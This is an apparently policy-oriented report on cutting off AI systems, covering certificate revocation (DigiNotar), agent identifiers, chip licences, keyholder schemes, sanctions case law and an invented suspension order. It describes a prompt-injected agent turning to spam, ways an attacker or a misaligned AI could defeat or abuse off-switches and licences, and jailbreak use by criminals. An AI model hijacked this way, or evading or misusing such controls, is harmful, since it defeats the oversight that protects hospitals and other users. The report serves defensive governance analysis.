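The cutoff must also be commensurate with the injury. According to the official commentary in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, a state whose countermeasures are disproportionate may itself be responsible for a breach. As far as possible, A must choose measures that let it resume performing its obligations later. It could easily restore access to the model but could not undo the harm to a patient whose treatment came too late. Countermeasures must not affect obligations to protect fundamental human rights, so A would do better to leave the hospitals connected and cut off, for example, the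 government's own use of AI.

Governments disagree about which of these conditions bind them. Chatham House notes that the United States accepted necessity and proportionality but considered the other conditions "far from clear". The articles leave open whether a state that is not itself injured may take countermeasures, which matters if allies want to join a cutoff. The hospitals have no right of challenge under these rules and would have to find a court that would hear their case, as the Saudi businessman in the Kadi case did.

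### From payment networks to AI models

Swift is hard to replace because a bank's partners have to join the new network too, and few foreign banks joined Russia's. Khan and Nayara, by contrast, could change email providers within days and still write to everyone they knew, because all email services exchange messages under common standards. An AI model is more like email in this respect, since a hospital can adopt another model without persuading other hospitals to do the same.

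Disconnections can also drive away customers who were never targets. In August 2026 the Russian economist Ksenia Bondarenko argued that excluding Iran's trading partners from Swift would damage confidence in the dollar, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian analyst warns US financial threats against Iran's partners risk dollar* (2026). Her position at a Moscow university may influence her view, and Matvos and Neiman found hardly any shift from the dollar to the yuan outside heavily sanctioned countries. But customers can leave a software supplier, as the ICC did, more easily than they can leave a currency.

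| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can cut users off | The provider, if its home government orders it to | Nobody, for copies on users' own machines |
| Finding a substitute | Easy for routine work, hard for the most advanced abilities | Rarely necessary |
| Harm to bystanders | High if other firms' products depend on the model | Mostly limited to users who rent access from a cloud company |
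| Loss of trust | Customers look for foreign or open-weight models | Small, since existing copies keep working |

A cutoff of hosted models would need support from more governments than the Swift disconnections did. If the United States acted alone, users could turn to Chinese providers. Organisations in the two countries released most of the frontier models in Akimitsu's sample, so a joint cutoff would leave users few substitutes apart from the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

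## Certificates, agent identifiers and chip licences that can be revoked

Ukraine's 2022 letter to ICANN also asked for the revocation of Russian websites' security certificates. ICANN does not issue these certificates, but the companies that do, and the makers of web browsers, can make a website practically unreachable by revoking or rejecting its certificate. The site's server keeps running and its address still works, but visitors' browsers show a warning or refuse to connect. An authority could similarly cut off an AI agent or a chip by withdrawing a permission that other systems, or the chip itself, check before doing any work.

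### How browsers check a website

When you visit your bank's website, your browser checks that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank's server sends a certificate, a file that links the site's address to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, usually a company, has checked who controls the address and signed the file. Each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts, and its browser rejects certificates from any others.

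An authority can revoke a single certificate, for example after a thief copies the website's key. It either adds the certificate to a public revocation list or answers individual enquiries from browsers about it. Neither method works very well. According to heise online's *Let's Encrypt*, a certificate with a stolen key can in practice stay in use until it expires. Individual enquiries also reveal to the authority which websites a person visits. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives this as the main reason Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, stopped answering them on 6 August 2025.

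Let's Encrypt has also turned to certificates that last only six days. According to its *Upcoming Features* (2025), these certificates expire so soon that they need no revocation information. The authority can cut off a website by not renewing its certificate.

A browser maker can take the far more drastic step of ceasing to trust an authority, which invalidates the certificates of all that authority's customers.

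### The end of DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included much of the Dutch government. According to *Black Tulip*, the final report of the security firm that investigated (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder broke into its network in June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it told neither the browser makers nor the government. It had missed a certificate for Google's domain, which someone used for weeks to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. Its existence became public on 28 August.

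Microsoft removed DigiNotar from its list of trusted authorities the next day. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did the same that week and made the removal permanent. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had kept quiet, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and people were already using them. The second reason ruled out a narrower measure. The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's records and could have made certificates that looked identical to genuine ones, so Hoogstraaten's team concluded that no DigiNotar certificate could be trusted.

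Another authority, Comodo, had issued false certificates after a break-in that March. Mozilla kept trusting Comodo because it had reported the problem immediately and contained it. Treating the two companies differently gave other authorities a good reason to report break-ins quickly.

Even after the removal, DigiNotar's certificates could still count as valid if another authority had vouched for them, so Mozilla (2011) added an explicit block on 6 September. An AI agent whose certificate is revoked might likewise find a second certifier.

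The Dutch government at first thought its own DigiNotar certificates were safe, and Mozilla exempted them at the government's request. After an audit showed that they were not safe, the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, announced on television at about one in the morning on 3 September that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar. The state put its own manager in charge of the company's operations.

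Replacing DigiNotar's certificates took longer than withdrawing trust in them. The company had issued 57,956 in the Netherlands, according to CIO's *Dutch government struggles to deal with DigiNotar hack*. Many of them secured automatic traffic between computers. The vehicle registry, for instance, could switch only at the same time as the police, the insurers and every other organisation connected to it. The government therefore asked Microsoft to hold back its next update, which would have blocked the certificates completely. Forstrom (2011), in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*, confirms that Microsoft agreed to delay it for a week, in the Netherlands only.

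The delay limited the damage. Payments, the railways and Schiphol airport kept working, although IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* cites a newspaper report that the government told citizens to return to pen and paper. But for another week, Dutch computers might accept a false certificate unless the update had been installed manually. Nico van Eijk, a professor of information law, asked in Computers & Law (2013) how officials had weighed that risk against the disruption. He also found no legal basis for essential steps, including taking over DigiNotar's operations and negotiating with Microsoft.

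The telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September and gave it 14 days to withdraw the certificates it had issued for legally binding signatures. DigiNotar challenged the decision in court, as did notaries and bailiffs who depended on the company, and they lost. The company was bankrupt by 20 September, but the browser makers had in effect closed it more than two weeks earlier without a hearing.

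One reader of Mozilla's announcement complained that Mozilla had acted as "judge, jury and executioner" and had punished thousands of innocent customers. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser. That answer would be fair if one browser maker had acted alone, but it is much less convincing here because all the large ones made the same decision within days.

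In 2025 Google used a gentler method against two certificate authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. After a year of what Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) calls "patterns of concerning behavior", its Chrome browser stopped trusting new certificates from them. Certificates issued up to 31 July 2025 stayed valid, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates*, so existing websites had time to find another supplier. Chunghwa told Focus Taiwan that it expected to finish the work needed to regain Chrome's trust by March 2026. A phased cutoff suits enforcement well because the offender loses new business while its existing customers are largely spared, though it would be useless against an intruder with false certificates.

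### Identifiers for AI agents

When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could block them but could not tell whose they were. To address this kind of problem, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate ID for each running "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one agent working for one user. The ID would include a unique identifier and information such as the deployer's name, past incidents and links to any other agents the instance has created. An aircraft's tail number similarly lets people look up that plane's maintenance history.

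Existing credentials are narrower. A service can cancel an agent's access token, but the agent can keep operating on every other service. Internet addresses change, and many users may share one.

An agent's ID is useful only if the service receiving it can verify that nobody altered it on the way, that the stated issuer created it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Encrypted connections and digital signatures, which websites already use, handle the first two checks. The third requires a technical link between the ID and the agent's messages, so that a thief cannot use a copied ID with another agent.

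*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds certificates that attest to an agent's properties, such as the tools it can use or how closely a human supervises it. The issuer could later revoke them. Neither paper describes a complete revocation, but their proposals can be combined. Suppose a retired teacher uses an agent to look for second-hand books in shops and online forums.

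1. At 9:00 the deployer starts the agent and gives it an identifier. An independent certifier signs a certificate for that identifier, valid for one day.
2. The agent presents the certificate to a forum. The forum's software checks the signature, confirms that the certificate belongs to this agent, looks for it on the certifier's revocation list and lets the agent in.
3. At 10:00 the agent reads a web page that contains a hidden malicious instruction, and it begins to post spam. The forum blocks the identifier and alerts the deployer and the certifier.
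4. A bookshop reports the same identifier. The deployer does not answer. The certifier examines both reports and at 10:20 adds the certificate to its signed revocation list.
5. Services that require a valid certificate refuse the agent as soon as they download the new list. A shop that updates its copy every hour, on the hour, keeps serving the agent until 11:00.
6. At 14:00 the deployer finally shuts the agent down, informs the teacher and starts a clean one. The certifier checks that the malicious instruction is gone and issues a new certificate.

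For most of the time between 10:20 and 14:00, the agent is still running but can do little at services that check certificates. Elsewhere it can carry on as before. Chan and colleagues (2024) recommended only limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly in settings such as large payments and contact with people, and thought that services should still admit agents without IDs. Admitting them is sensible for privacy and for small developers, but it lets a revoked agent return without an ID unless the service heavily restricts unidentified agents.

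People who run an agent on their own computers have no deployer to issue it an ID, so Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt. Such a service could confirm that an agent has an ID, but hardly that the agent is safe. Certifiers may also fail to do their job. One company that sold privacy seals to websites often carried out no checks, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

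Two protocols released or extended in 2025 provide parts of an identity system. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created to connect models to tools, gained an authorisation procedure based on OAuth, a common way of granting one program limited access to another. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets an agent publish a "card" describing what it can do. Neither gave every running agent an identifier that all services recognise and an issuer can revoke. Chan and colleagues point out that OAuth permissions cannot link an agent's activity at one service to its activity at another.

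*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers a way to trace agents without registering them all in advance. An investigator places a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the company running the model searches its own traffic for that text. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. A second type, which relies on meaning rather than exact words, also survived paraphrasing, and filtering it out made the agent worse at its task. Hugging Face could perhaps have used this method in July to identify OpenAI, if OpenAI had agreed to search its traffic.

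### A separate entrance for agents

Services could also separate agents from people, through what Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. A payment company, for example, might run an ordinary website for people and give agents a different interface or a dedicated set of internet addresses. If a malicious instruction began to spread from agent to agent, the company could close the agents' channel and leave the website open. Some hospitals already keep different kinds of medical data on separate networks for a similar reason.

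Closing a channel also cuts off harmless agents and the people who rely on them. But the company does not need to know which agents are dangerous or who owns them, so the method is useful in the first hours of an attack. It works only if agents use the channel. Services could attract them by offering faster and more reliable access there and limiting how many requests anyone can make through the human website. Chan and colleagues warned in January 2025 that there might be little time to establish such channels, since agents would soon be able to use ordinary websites well.

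### Chips that need a fresh licence

All these methods depend on other systems to refuse the agent. A model doing harmful work entirely inside its owner's data centre never has to present an identifier to them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the check into the chip instead.

Each chip would contain thousands of tiny circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and permits it only while the block has a usage allowance. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number with a secret key. The block checks the signature against a matching public key in its circuits and adds a fixed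 amount to its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops. The owner cannot reuse an old licence because each new one needs a new random number.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the chip around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Each block would be limited to about 40,000 transistors. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this limit tight once designers add protection against physical attacks.

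Petrie's chips stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. Websites with long-lived certificates, by contrast, keep running until someone revokes their permission.

| | Runs unless revoked | Stops unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A one-year website certificate | A six-day certificate or a chip licence |
| When the cutoff takes effect | When other systems learn of the revocation | When the current permission runs out |
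| If the authority is unreachable | The target keeps running | The target eventually stops |
| How a banned target could keep going | It blocks news of the revocation | It obtains a forged renewal |
| How an attacker could stop an innocent target | By forging a revocation | By blocking its renewals |

Stopping chips by default is more reliable but can be slow. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not halt legitimate work. If an authority had refused to renew three-day licences from the moment the Hugging Face break-in began, the break-in could have been over before the last chip stopped. Petrie also measures each licence's allowance in operations, so a licence would last twice as long on a chip running at half speed. Chip licences are therefore poorly suited to emergencies, but they would work well against stolen or smuggled chips, or against a developer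 that has ignored orders for weeks.

Chip licences would also create a new danger for hospitals and other essential users. Because a chip's allowance resets to zero when it powers on, every chip that lost power in a blackout would need a new licence, even if its old one had days left. Communications might still be down at that point. For network failures, Petrie proposes sending licences by satellite or physically delivering them on storage devices. Essential users would need one of these options set up in advance.

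### What engineers have built so far

Ansari rated 20 hardware measures for controlling AI on a four-step scale, from deployable now to speculative. Five of the measures are relevant to stopping a system.

| Measure | Rating in April 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company suspends a customer | Deployable now | Customers can move abroad or use their own chips |
| Software verifies a chip's location | Near term | It needs a network of reference servers |
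| A chip stops without a fresh licence | Needs research and development | Years of chip design and replacement |
| An authority disables chips remotely | Needs research and development; politically speculative | Other countries' sovereignty |
| Several parties must approve a training run | Speculative | No prototype exists |

Some of the components are already on sale. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by paying for a licence. Nvidia's H100 has a built-in identity key, checks that its firmware is genuine and can prove this to an outsider. But Nvidia designed these protections for clouds that several customers share, not to resist an owner who attacks the chip itself. Petrie has also proposed a version that uses existing hardware, which would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat.

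The full design would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely. If the leading chipmakers started in earnest now, the chips would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2034. Older chips would meanwhile keep running without controls. Authorities could keep a registry of them or rely on cloud companies to refuse dangerous customers, but neither would stop a chip already hidden.

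Supporters of these controls acknowledge that they need much more development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes chip licences in a plan to halt dangerous training worldwide but concedes that some of its mechanisms are not ready. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie co-wrote, describes its governance mechanisms as rough sketches that may not all be practical, "much less desirable".

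A narrower licence may be easier to introduce. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers licences for individual deployments of a model, which a provider could enforce much as cloud companies now control access to computing power. An authority could then withdraw permission for one dangerous use without stopping the chips that serve other users. Like other controls on providers, these licences would not affect models downloaded to private machines.

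### Forged orders and stolen keys

Perez points out that a stop can fail because nobody uses it or because someone uses it without cause. An attacker might forge a shutdown order to switch off a hospital's AI systems, or a company might forge one to switch off a rival's. A digital signature guards against this by proving who sent the order. The order also needs a date or a one-time number so that an attacker can't record a genuine order and resend it later.

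Petrie's design has no stop order to forge, but an attacker could destroy or steal the authoriser's keys. Destroying them would eventually disable every chip that depends on them, so Petrie recommends keeping backup copies in several places. Stealing them would let the attacker issue unlimited licences, so Petrie also recommends secure hardware, strict physical access and different keys for different batches of chips. The DigiNotar case shows that secure hardware is not enough. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a protected device, but an intruder issued false certificates without removing the keys.

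A valid signature also doesn't show that an order is justified. In the example of the teacher's agent, the certifier acted on two reports, so a dishonest bookseller with two accounts might get a competitor's agent's certificate revoked. The certifier should check such reports against the agent's records when it can, and let the deployer contest a revocation quickly.

A more capable attacker might be an AI system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how to protect an off-switch from a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend), which might use the switch to shut down other AI systems.

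### How many keyholders?

The usual answer to theft and abuse is to divide the power among several keyholders. If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* keyholders, a thief has to steal *k* keys, and it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop the chips. With five keyholders and three required signatures, a thief needs three keys, and three refusals stop the chips. If all five must sign, theft becomes very hard, but any one government can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If only two must sign, it takes four refusals to stop the chips, but a thief needs only two keys.

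Petrie and co-authors have suggested requiring approval from all or a majority of a defined group of governments. A majority looks much safer, because under a unanimity rule one lost key or one angry government could cause a shutdown. The group would also need a rule for members that do not reply. If licences lapsed whenever the governments failed to agree, a diplomatic deadlock could cut off hospitals that nobody meant to target. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing this power.

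Countries that import their chips would be most vulnerable if a single party held the licensing keys. In June 2026 the US government could cut foreigners off from two hosted models, but not from open-weight models on their own machines. If it alone could license the chips, it could stop the open-weight models too. Importing countries would probably refuse to buy such chips or insist on sharing control of the keys, perhaps through a treaty body. Even with shared control, they would have reason to keep some older chips.

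## The Kadi case and the right to contest an international sanction

If several governments jointly refused to license a company's chips, the company might struggle to find a court to hear its objections, because each government could say it was only carrying out a joint decision. The European Union made much the same argument against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets it froze in 2001 after a UN committee put him on its sanctions list. Kadi needed more than eleven years of litigation to establish that EU judges can examine such a sanction and the evidence for it.

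### From a UN list to a frozen account

From 1999, the UN Security Council used its powers under the UN Charter, including Article 41, to require all states to freeze the assets of the Taliban and, later, of people associated with Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. A sanctions committee made up of all the Security Council's members decided which names went on the sanctions list.

The United States designated Kadi as a terrorist on 12 October 2001 and asked the committee to list him. The committee listed him five days later. On 19 October the European Commission added his name to an EU regulation, so every bank in the Union had to freeze his assets. Nobody told him what the evidence was. He sued that December, according to the European Court of Justice's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), the final judgment in his case.

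The EU's lower court dismissed the claim in 2005. The UN had left the EU no choice about whom to list, so the court thought that reviewing the EU's freeze would amount to reviewing the Security Council's decision. It checked only for breaches of *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law that no state may set aside, and found none.

### Why EU judges could review a UN sanction

On 3 September 2008 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling and annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi. NYU Law School's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008) reproduces the judgment. The judges reasoned that they were reviewing only the EU's regulation, not the UN resolution behind it. Every EU act must respect fundamental rights to be lawful, and no international agreement can change that. The UN Charter also lets each member carry out the Security Council's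 decisions through its own legal procedures, which may include court review.

This distinction is more convincing in law than in practice. An EU country that released Kadi's money would still have broken its obligations under the UN Charter, which prevail over those in any other treaty. In the later appeal, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, argued that the ruling put member states in an impossible position and endangered the uniform application of UN sanctions. The court found no reason to depart from its earlier ruling.

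The EU judges might have been more willing to refrain from reviewing the sanction if the UN had offered Kadi a fair hearing. He could ask the UN sanctions committee to remove his name, but only his government could make submissions on the request. The committee did not have to show him its evidence or explain a refusal, and any one of its members could block his removal.

The judges accepted that the EU did not have to warn Kadi before it first froze his assets, because a warning would have let him move the money. But the EU had to give him its grounds when it listed him, or as soon as possible afterwards, and let him answer them. Almost seven years later it had still given him no grounds, so he could not defend himself and the judges could not check whether the listing was justified.

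The court also found that the EU had violated Kadi's right to property. A freeze could be justified in principle, partly because national authorities could release money for food, rent and medical treatment, but the EU had imposed this one without giving him any chance to put his case.

Even so, the judges kept the freeze in force for up to three months. The EU had not followed a fair procedure, but that did not prove Kadi was innocent, and lifting the freeze immediately would have let him move his money out of reach before the EU could correct its mistake.

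### The second listing and the final judgment

In October 2008 the UN committee released a summary of its reasons. The Commission sent it to Kadi and gave him until 10 November to comment. He asked to see the evidence and sent documents showing that officials in Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had looked into similar suspicions and decided not to pursue criminal inquiries further. On 28 November the Commission decided to keep him on the list. It answered his comments ten days later.

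Kadi sued again, and the lower court annulled the new regulation in 2010. The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed. While the appeal was pending, the UN committee removed him from its list on 5 October 2012 (United Nations' *Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Deletes Entry of Yasin Abdullah Ezzedine Qadi* (2012)). Its chairman said it had followed a recommendation from the UN Ombudsperson, who reviews requests for removal (Associated Press' *UN removes Saudi businessman from blacklist* (2012)). The EU deleted his name the following week, almost eleven years after the freeze began.

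The Court of Justice still decided the appeal, and on 18 July 2013 it ruled for Kadi. Delisting ends a sanction without any admission that it was wrong, while annulment treats the listing as if it had never existed. The judges noted that annulment can help restore a person's reputation.

They also require the EU, when it carries out a UN listing, to give the person at least the UN's summary of reasons, let them respond, and examine the response carefully and impartially. For a renewed listing, the EU must do this before it decides, because it no longer needs the element of surprise. If the person sues, the EU must prove at least one reason sufficient to justify the listing, and the person does not have to prove the allegations false.

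The Commission could not meet this standard because it had no evidence beyond the UN's summary, which made five allegations. One, that unnamed Albanian firms had passed money to unnamed extremists, was too vague to answer. Three others were specific enough, but the Commission produced nothing to support them. The remaining one concerned a man hired to run the European offices of Kadi's foundation. Kadi admitted hiring him in 1992 on the recommendation of an alleged al-Qaeda financier. The judges thought this might have justified listing Kadi in 2002 but was too old to justify keeping him on the list in 2008.

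European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) describes this review of the facts as perhaps the most far-reaching part of the judgment. The EU's judges came close to deciding whether the UN committee itself was right.

### How a court can handle secret evidence

Governments often base sanctions on intelligence that they do not want the target to see. Under the 2013 judgment, they can withhold it from the target, but they cannot cite its secrecy to withhold it from the judges. The judges first decide whether there is a good reason to keep it from the target. If there is not, and the authority still refuses to disclose it, the judges disregard it. If there is, the judges can have a summary given to the target, and they must consider whether the evidence is less convincing because the target could not answer it.

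Under these rules a government gains little by overstating the need for secrecy. But the rules work only if the authority defending the sanction in court has the evidence. The Commission could ask the UN committee for more evidence and, through the committee, could also ask the country that had proposed the listing. The UN's rules did not oblige the committee to supply anything beyond the summary.

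British courts can hear secret evidence in closed sessions, where security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represent the excluded party's interests. When the Iranian Bank Mellat challenged British sanctions, the trial judge gave a closed judgment as well as an open one. The Court of Appeal held a short closed hearing but found that it did not need a closed judgment, according to the UK Supreme Court (2013). Secret material may therefore matter less to the outcome than a government expects.

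### When the target should have a hearing first

In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered all UK financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The order was an interoperability cutoff because it shut the bank out of a market without closing the bank itself. The UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013) records the bank's estimate that it was losing about $25 million in revenue a year. The bank also could not withdraw €183 million it had deposited with its part-owned subsidiary in London.

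In June 2013 the Supreme Court set the order aside, partly because the Treasury had given the bank no warning. Lord Sumption, quoted in The Hindu, called the duty to give notice and a hearing before using such a drastic power "one of the oldest principles of what would now be called public law". The UK Supreme Court's official summary, *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), lists the exceptions: where Parliament has excluded the duty, or where a hearing would be impractical or defeat the purpose of the order.

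None of these applied to Bank Mellat. The bank could rearrange its affairs as easily after the order as before it, so a warning would have disadvantaged the Treasury very little. The Treasury could also have given the bank advance sight of the material that a judge later made it disclose. The bank's right to sue afterwards was not an adequate substitute, because the order took effect immediately.

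The decision is consistent with Kadi's case, in which a warning could have given him time to empty the accounts before the freeze. But three of the nine judges disagreed. They pointed out that Parliament had written a detailed procedure that did not include a prior hearing, and thought that deciding case by case whether to consult would put the Treasury in too difficult a position. Their concern would be more serious in an AI emergency, where an official might have to decide within minutes whether to consult.

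By five votes to four, the court also held that it was arbitrary to single out Bank Mellat when comparable banks posed the same risk. The statute limited the order to one year, so it had expired more than two and a half years before the bank won in court. By the time it expired, however, an EU asset freeze had largely replaced it.

### Two Swiss cases in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU body, has considered UN sanctions in countries outside the EU courts' jurisdiction. Youssef Nada, a businessman on the UN's list, lived in Campione d'Italia, a tiny Italian enclave in Switzerland. When Switzerland applied a UN travel ban to him, he could hardly leave the enclave. In 2012 the Strasbourg court held that Switzerland had violated his rights, because it had some freedom in how it applied the ban and had not taken enough account of his situation. The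 court also found that the UN's delisting procedure did not provide effective judicial protection, a finding that the EU's judges cited in Kadi's case the following year.

Khalaf Al-Dulimi had been head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services, according to the UN. In 2006 Switzerland ordered the confiscation of about 270 million Swiss francs belonging to him and a company he managed, because a UN committee had listed both. He had asked to give evidence to the committee in person, but it never acted on the request, even though the Swiss government supported his application to be removed from the list. The Swiss Federal Court checked only that he and the company were on the list and that the assets belonged to them, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016).

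The Strasbourg court ruled by 15 votes to 2 that Switzerland had violated the right to a hearing, according to the Swiss Government's *Switzerland breached European Convention in Al-Dulimi case* (2016). The Swiss authorities should first have made sure that the listings were not arbitrary (European Sanctions' *ECHR says Switzerland sanctions violated right to fair hearing* (2016)). This standard is lower than the EU's, which requires the authority to prove at least one reason for the listing. But it still prevents a government from defending a sanction merely by pointing to the UN's list.

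### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council created the office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009, fifteen months after Kadi's first victory. A person on the list can petition the Ombudsperson directly. The Ombudsperson spends about four months gathering information from governments and another two discussing the case with the petitioner. Either stage can take up to two months longer. The Ombudsperson then gives the sanctions committee a report with a recommendation.

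At first, the committee could ignore a recommendation to remove someone from the list, and a single member could keep a person on it by objecting. Since 2011, a name recommended for removal comes off the list 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all its members agree to keep it there or one of them refers the case to the Security Council.

The office had accepted 111 petitions by 26 September 2024 (United Nations, 2024). Of the 102 cases that had gone through the whole process, the committee had granted 71 and refused 31, removing 66 people and 28 organisations from the list (United Nations, 2024). At least one more removal followed in June 2025. The success rate of about 70 percent suggests that the list contained many weak or outdated entries, although people with strong cases are probably more likely to apply.

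Kadi benefited from the Ombudsperson's office, but his lawyers still objected before the Court of Justice that petitioners do not see the evidence against them and have no right to address the committee, which makes the decision. The Ombudsperson cannot force governments to hand over information, and if a case is referred to the Security Council, any of the five permanent members can use a veto. In January 2011 the office itself had noted that it lacked access to classified material and that petitioners did not know which country had accused them. The judges agreed that the UN's procedure, even with its improvements, did not guarantee effective judicial protection.

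The office also depends on the Security Council, whose decisions it reviews. The Council has to renew the office's mandate periodically, and the current one runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. In 2024 the Ombudsperson was still discussing with member states how to make the office more independent. The office covers only the list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, so Al-Dulimi, who was on the list for Iraq, could not have used it.

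### An invented order to suspend an AI model

None of these courts has considered an order to suspend an AI model, but an invented case can show how their reasoning might apply. Suppose a treaty has created an international AI council that can require member states to suspend dangerous models. In 2031, the council orders Spain to suspend a model hosted by a company in Valencia. An informant has told a foreign intelligence service that criminals have jailbroken the model and are using it to plan attacks on water systems. Two hundred hospitals in Spain, Morocco and Chile use the same model to check prescriptions.

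Suppose Spain obeys the council's order within an hour, and the company sues. After the Al-Dulimi ruling, Spain could not defend itself merely by showing that the council had issued the order. If Spain had acted under an EU regulation, the EU would also have to prove at least one reason sufficient to justify the measure. A company in the United States or China would depend on its own country's courts, which these European rulings do not bind.

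Whether Spain should have warned the company depends on what the company could have done with the warning. A provider that was helping the criminals might copy the model's weights to another country, which would justify acting without warning, as the judges allowed in Kadi's case. An innocent provider has little reason to copy them and might point out within minutes that closing five accounts would stop the attack. The warning would need to include details. The 90-minute deadline that Anthropic reportedly received in June 2026 included none, so the company had no allegation to answer.

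Much of the evidence could be disclosed without endangering the informant.

| Information | Provider | Independent testers | Judge and cleared lawyer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model did, and in which version | Yes | Yes | Yes | In outline |
| The exact text of the jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which country raised the alarm | Usually | Not needed | Yes | Later, if safe |
| Who the informant is | No | No | Only if the case depends on it | No |

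An allegation about an AI model is easier to check than the evidence against Kadi. Nobody could rerun a conversation from 1992, but independent testers can try the jailbreak on the suspended model the same day. If it works, the council can justify the order without relying on the informant. If it fails, the judge has good reason to doubt the allegation but not to dismiss it, because the criminals may have used a different version or the model may behave differently when tested. The evidence would also go out of date much faster than in Kadi's case, since a test of one version proves little about a version the company has repaired a few days later.

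The testers should try the same jailbreak on rival models. If the rivals all give equally dangerous answers, the company could argue, as Bank Mellat did, that the council had arbitrarily singled it out. Anthropic made a similar point about rival models in June 2026. The council could reply that criminals were actually using this model, which would be a stronger answer than the Treasury had against Bank Mellat.

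The hospitals have a weaker legal position than the company. In Kadi's first case, the EU's judges repeated that an important aim can justify serious losses even for people not responsible for the problem. But the hospitals mainly need their service back, and they can get that without proving the order unlawful. The council could let them apply for an exemption, as people on the UN's list could for food and medicine, and have an official on duty to decide within an hour. In this case, the company could keep a separate connection open for prescription checks and block everything else.

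Spain, Morocco and Chile should also be able to complain, because they may know about harm that the council has overlooked. But they should not be the only ones who can. Switzerland's support did not get Al-Dulimi a hearing, and a government may prefer not to offend the country that raised the alarm.

A judgment years later would do little for a patient who had already received the wrong dose. The order should therefore lapse after perhaps 72 hours unless a judge from a standing panel confirms it. The council should have to produce its test results within that time. If the judge found a procedural fault but the tests showed a real danger, the suspension could continue for a few days while the council corrected the fault. The three months that the court gave the EU in Kadi's case would be far too long.

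For losses in the first hours, money is often the only remedy left. The treaty's members could pay into a fund that promptly compensates hospitals and other bystanders, whether or not the order was justified. The fund would also compensate the company if the order was unjustified. The country that reported the threat could pay a larger share if it had been careless or dishonest. It should not have to pay for an honest mistake, because governments might then not report the next threat.

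## Shutting uncertified countries out of AI trade

An international AI body could put pressure on a country without the power to suspend a model. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would inspect how well governments regulate their AI companies and certify the countries that meet a common standard. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified ones and could also stop selling them specialised chips. The import ban would be an interoperability cutoff, because a model from an uncertified country could keep running at home but would lose its customers in certified countries. The proposal does not cover military AI.

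### From the first standard to the ban

The members would first agree on minimum rules for every national regulator to enforce. Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system as an example. A developer would need permission for any training run of more than about 10²⁴ calculations, and would have to describe the data and hardware in advance. Companies that train large models and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would also need licences. A data centre could lose its licence for renting computing power to an unlicensed developer.

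The IAIO would then audit each government to check whether it had put the rules into law and could enforce them. It would not inspect companies unless their government asked it to. This should make the plan easier for the United States and China to accept, since foreign inspectors inside a leading developer could learn its trade secrets. A small country with few experts could have the IAIO monitor its companies and still impose the penalties itself.

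Some governments might struggle to show that they can enforce the rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no enforcement powers at the AI safety institutes of ten countries, including Britain, Japan and France, although other regulators in those countries may have them.

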